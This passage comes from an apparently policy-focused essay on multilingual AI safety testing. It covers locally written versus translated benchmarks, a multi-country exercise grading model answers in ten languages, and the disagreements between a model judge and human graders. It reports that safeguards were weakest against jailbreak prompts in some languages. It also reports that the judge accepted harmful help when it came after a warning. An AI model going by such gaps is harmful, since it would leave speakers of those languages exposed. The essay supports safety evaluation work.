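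*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), another Indian test, used 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and Indian politics, a quarter of them harmless. Researchers with regional expertise wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. GPT-4o graded 60,000 answers from ten models, and bilingual annotators checked 3,000. Of all the answers, 18.7% were unsafe, but the rate ranged by model from 1.0% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen 1.5.

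Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that only 12.8% of prompts got the same verdict in all 12 languages. This measure is very strict, because even if each verdict independently had an 84% chance of matching the usual one for its prompt, all 12 would match only about one time in eight. A change from a safe answer to a refusal also counts as a disagreement, though neither does any harm. And because they did not test the same models on generic prompts, their results can't show how much the Indian content adds.

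**Japan's** AnswerCarefully (Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) deals only with safety. It contains 1,800 questions that need careful handling, each with a reference answer. The risk categories come from English datasets, but the writers composed the questions by hand for Japanese society. Developers can use the dataset for both testing and training, and Suzuki and colleagues found that training on it made a Japanese model safer without making it less useful.

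South Korea offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between translated and local tests. For KoBBQ (2024), Jin and colleagues sorted the items in BBQ, an American bias test, into those that would work in Korea once translated, those that needed a different target group, and those that made no sense there. They then added four categories, including region of origin and educational background, and surveyed Koreans to check that the stereotypes were real. The questions are multiple-choice, so scoring does not depend on a grader's sense of what is offensive. Models showed different levels of bias on KoBBQ than on a machine translation of BBQ. A country that relied on the translation would therefore have misjudged the bias of its models.

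### Local wording and local harms

A local test may cover different harms from a translated one, or the same harms in different words. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* varied only the wording. Native speakers corrected Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili machine translations of harmful English prompts. They then rewrote each prompt with local references and more natural phrasing, but kept its harmful purpose. The average probability that four small models would begin a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the adapted ones.

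Adaptation made almost no difference, but models that hardly ever refuse a literal prompt have little room to do worse on an adapted one. The measure also misses refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language. Swahili in Llama is more informative because it was the only case where a substantial part of the English refusal signal survived inside the model, about 27% with the literal prompts and 28% with the adapted ones. So for small models in these languages, the language itself seems a bigger obstacle than any cultural reference.

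Mustafa and Wu cite a Chinese result that seems to point the other way. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in Flames, a test that draws partly on Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language tests. Those two tests used simpler prompts, so much of the difference may come from the difficulty of the Flames prompts.

The case for local testers is therefore stronger for identifying harms than for wording prompts. Local testers add caste and regional origin to the list of harms to test for, and they can recognise a stereotype in a choice of names. There is much less evidence that adding local references to a well-translated request will make a model grant what it would otherwise refuse, though the results from everyday Malay and Indonesian suggest that informal language should be tested separately.

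### Comparing results between countries

Critics can object that scores from locally written tests are hard to compare. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, testers gave each model different prompts, and annotators differed on what counted as harmful. If Vietnam reports more failures than Japan, the cause could be the models, the prompts or the annotators.

IMDA proposes that countries define their own risks but follow the same procedure for designing the exercise, training annotators and analysing the results, so that they can rely on each other's findings. A shared procedure helps, but the 2024 annotators already had a common guide, and the share of cases they upheld still varied widely between countries. Asking every country's annotators to grade the same set of answers would at least show how much stricter some are than others.

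Another reply is to combine the two kinds of test. Mustafa and Wu recommend including a minimum amount of native-written material in every multilingual benchmark, stating how much of the rest is translated, and publishing results for each language. The translated part then allows comparison across languages, and the native-written part covers what translation misses. KoBBQ's method of sorting items is one way to decide which belong in the translated part. This work takes considerable resources. One benchmark in 28 languages paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts, and a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages needed more than 20 institutions.

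The people who write a local test also may not represent everyone it is meant to cover, so a national test can overlook a minority much as an American test overlooks caste. About two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic test with participants from eight countries, came from Egypt. India's team in the 2024 exercise worked only in English and Hindi, though IMDA reported that IndiaAI was considering a similar exercise in more of the country's languages.

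Many decisions, though, don't require comparing countries. A government choosing a chatbot for public services needs to know which model best avoids local harms, and it can find out by giving every model the same local prompts. This is one reason the organisers in 2024 rewarded success with a single prompt, which is easier to turn into a reusable test than a long conversation. Comparing countries matters more to developers and foreign institutes, which have to decide which countries' failures to address first.

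## National institutes or shared testing

Foreign institutes have already done some of the testing that supporters of national capacity expect them to neglect. In 2025 every member of the Network except the United States joined a testing exercise in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

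The participants took prompts from three existing test sets and produced more than 6,000 new translations, correcting any machine translations they used. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to judge the answers. Speakers of the languages at the institutes then graded the answers too, with each institute covering one to three languages. Where a human and the judge model disagreed, the human's verdict counted.

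On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers as safe and relevant, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English as well as the low-resource languages. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreak prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. In Swahili the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on one kind of harm, so a Swahili speaker's safety again depended heavily on the choice of model. Vij and colleagues do not identify which scores belong to which model, so a Kenyan ministry could not use them to choose between the two.

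English did worse than other languages on privacy. It trailed the best-scoring language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other, though comparing it with the best of nine overstates the typical gap. Some of the safer-looking answers may also have been useless, since the Telugu grader marked many answers harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question.

The results come from a single run in each language, with few graders, and both models date from 2024. They are weak evidence about the models people use now, but better evidence that institutes can divide this work. The exercise's main aims were to develop a common approach to multilingual safety testing and to find out how well a model judge compares with human graders.

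### Where the model judge and the humans disagreed

The judge's verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. In the other four languages the rate was 5% or less. The rates do not fall as the amount of training text rises, since Japanese has far more of it than Swahili or Malay. Graders in some countries may have been stricter, and the Cantonese test left out jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement elsewhere.

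The rates may also combine two questions, whether an answer was acceptable and whether it counted as a refusal. France's institute found that humans and the judge agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, but disagreed about refusals in about 8% of cases on two of the test sets. The French figure of 8.3% may therefore mostly reflect disagreement about refusals.

The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. It made this mistake in English too, so clearer grading instructions might prevent much of it. Catching other mistakes required someone who spoke the language. In Farsi, a polite refusal often starts with an explanation, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the beginning. It also passed answers that declined to reveal defence secrets but recommended sending such information through messaging apps popular with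 Farsi speakers. It rejected a story about illegal ammunition when the hero had an Afghan name, after accepting the same story with a Western name.

A disagreement rate of 15% is as large as the gap between languages that the exercise was designed to measure. Unless the judge's errors in each direction cancel out, a study that relies on a model judge alone can't establish a gap of that size. This weakens many automated comparisons between languages, so every multilingual test needs some grading by people who read the language. A few part-time graders could do that from anywhere.

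### Borrowed speakers

Telugu is a language of southern India, and India took no part in the exercise. India was still not among the Network's ten members in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Canada's institute graded the answers in Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese. A country therefore doesn't need its own institute, or even membership of the Network, for somebody to test models in its languages.

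The Telugu test was limited, however. A single native speaker corrected the machine translations and graded the answers. None of the three test sets came from India. Some prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so they were about the private lives of people in Japan. One model replied in English to more than three-quarters of the prompts. The test could show roughly how well two models' safeguards worked in Telugu, but it was not designed to show whether the models would help with a fraud aimed at Telugu speakers or repeat a prejudice about caste.

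With Cantonese, the difficulty was deciding which place's law and customs to apply. The Canadian team translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts then no longer worked as tests. One assumed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was protected by copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. Hong Kong also protects works for 50 years after the author's death, so the prompt would not have worked under its law either. But the choice of law would matter a great deal in a test about insults to a monarch or what a newspaper may print.

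The annotator also had to follow a guide written in Singapore. Under that guide, an answer with usable details for making fake videos of a public figure was acceptable because it included a warning. The annotator applied the rule but called it questionable. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the annotator supplied knowledge of the language but had no design authority.

A shared testing programme can bring in speakers of a language to check whether safeguards against familiar harms still work in that language. But people in the country concerned have a much better claim to decide which laws and harms the test should cover. An AI safety institute could make those decisions, and so could a university, a consumer regulator or a group of community organisations.

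### What the Network has done since

The same nine members later tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. The fraud and leakage tests covered nine languages. They added Hindi and kept Telugu, again without India's participation, and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

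Such changes are a problem for a government that wants to know whether each new model is safe in its language. The Network covers the languages that its members can staff for a given exercise, and nobody has promised to repeat the Cantonese test. But membership gave Kenya, a country with few resources, some control over what the group tested. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, along with the simulated tools they needed, and the other 69 came from existing datasets.

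In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It explains how to choose tests, keep results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* notes that it covers automated evaluation with existing tests, but not red teaming or building new tests. A country that wants to test for harms nobody else has documented needs help most with those two tasks. The Network's next subject is agents.

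Several institutes have also moved away from such harms. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of Carnegie India essays (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), Tejas Bharadwaj writes that institutes now test for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, while earlier concerns included bias. This supports the third step of the argument more for cultural harms than for translated attacks, which the Network has now tested twice.

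### What developers promised in New Delhi

Developers could also do this work. On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, India's government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures, especially underrepresented ones. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and India's Sarvam AI. Those eleven do not include xAI or DeepSeek, which both make widely used models.

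The commitment on languages is voluntary, and the companies may choose their own tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). This seems to let a company meet the commitment with translated tests alone. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme in which developers describe how they manage risks. It mentions a deadline only for the usage data, which is due by the next summit.

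The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is working with three Indian partners, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, on locally relevant evaluations. This is good news for India, but fits the suspicion that large markets will get local tests first.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the commitments but fear they will become a box-checking exercise. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies, and they want civil society groups, researchers, regulators and AI safety institutes all involved. They say companies that test their own models should publish detailed results and tell the communities they consulted what changed. They also object that existing access schemes let companies choose their own evaluators, and they want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

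They suggest that civil society groups organise across national borders, by region or by features that languages share, such as tones or complex word forms. This makes technical sense. Farsi, Dari and Tajik, for example, are closely related and spoken in several countries, so three separate national institutes would duplicate much of the work. Organising this way makes less sense for harms that depend on a country's law or payment system.

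### India's own position

India has one of the best cases for a national institute because it has many languages, a large AI sector and harms that foreign tests miss. It announced an AI Safety Institute in 2025, but the institute appears in neither of the Network's joint exercises, so they provide no evidence of what it can do. Much of the Indian work described earlier, such as AI4Bharat's planned suite, came from outside the institute.

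Bharadwaj reports that the working group on safe and trusted AI at India's summit also proposed an AI Safety Commons, a global repository to help countries in the Global South test and deploy AI systems. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, includes a framework for what it calls the Trusted AI Commons. A repository like this could hold Telugu prompts about Indian frauds for Canada's institute to use, but it would not cover the cost of running them.

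In another essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt treats evaluation as too late a place to start and argues that inclusion depends on who produces a language, who digitises it and who helps to create the data. On this view, money for a testing institute might do more good if given to the communities whose writing is missing from the training data. But more training data can make a model more capable in a language before it makes the model safer, so a country would still need some testing.

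### Four arrangements compared

The table compares the main options from the point of view of a country with several low-resource languages.

| Arrangement | Cost to the country | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | High, every year | Only if developers agree | From developers and foreign states, but not from its own government | Whatever the government chooses |
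| Regional hub, such as Singapore's | Low: mainly speakers and translation checks | Not needed for testing applications or open models | The hub chooses most of the methods | Languages of countries that join |
| The Network | Moderate for members, low for others | Depends on each member's agreements | Members share control; outsiders have little | Languages that members can staff |
| Testing by developers | Almost none | Full | None, unless outsiders check the results | Probably the largest markets first |

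Developers have better access to their models than any outside tester. They can test a model in 50 languages before release, when repairs are easiest, and run the same test on every new version. A national institute can't force a foreign developer to hand over an unreleased model unless its government has leverage over the company. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, countries and companies agreed that states would test new models before deployment, but Bharadwaj says this works partly through partnerships with state-backed institutes. A new institute in a small market would have to negotiate such a partnership.

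Under a sensible division of labour, developers would run translated tests on every model and publish the results by language. Local groups would write the tests for local harms, and a hub or the Network would run those tests on released models and check a sample of the developers' grades. IMDA's proposed common procedure would help with part of this. The plan would probably cost the country far less than its own institute. Its weakness is that the country would depend on others to run the tests.

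Bharadwaj suggests a larger version, an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would audit models for the whole world, including their behaviour in local contexts, because evaluation is expensive and often confined to big companies and state-backed institutes. Bharadwaj also sees little political support for a global watchdog, and the United States used the Delhi summit to reject global governance of AI. A laboratory that published tests but had no enforcement powers might meet less resistance.

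### Objections and replies

**Testing AI for weapons risks hardly depends on culture**, so evidence about language can't justify a national laboratory for dangerous-capability testing. Secrecy is a better argument for national institutes. UK AISI's post summarises an argument by Canada's institute that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details, including biological and cyber datasets and information about jailbreaks. Withholding them is prudent, but a country outside the group that shares them may never see the findings that matter most to its security. It could seek membership of the Network or an agreement with one institute before it pays for its own laboratory.

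Attackers can use languages other than their own, so a South African institute that found a weakness in how a model handles Zulu would protect users everywhere, while South Africa paid for the work. Countries tend to underspend on work that mostly benefits others, which is a reason to share the cost. The same reasoning weighs against sharing it when the people harmed all live in one country. Other governments would gain little from a test for prejudice against rural Thais, so Thailand would probably have to fund it.

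An institute with a dozen staff cannot examine every new model in every local language. France's institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, advises evaluators with limited resources to first ask what decision a test will inform, then run light tests to see whether deeper work is worthwhile. A small team could follow that advice by testing the three or four models a health ministry is considering buying. This would be useful public capacity, but the team's work would be closer to a procurement office's than to that of Britain's institute.

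**Governments can use local values as a pretext for censorship.** A government that decides what counts as harm can include criticism of itself. The lèse-majesté tests in the Jingjai case show how easily this could happen. A Thai bank must obey the lèse-majesté law, so it has good reason to test its chatbot for violations. But if a state institute used the same test to give every foreign model a safety score, it would be reporting obedience to a speech law as safety.

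The definitions would still be political if foreigners wrote them. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American center, states that the center will keep advocating for US interests as the Network's discussions continue. A better safeguard is to report legal compliance separately from harm to people, and to publish the test categories and the names of the groups that wrote them. Independent testers of the kind Bhatia and colleagues want could then dispute a category, if they can work without their own government's permission. Where they need that permission, a national institute could make AI models less useful to the people it is supposed to protect.
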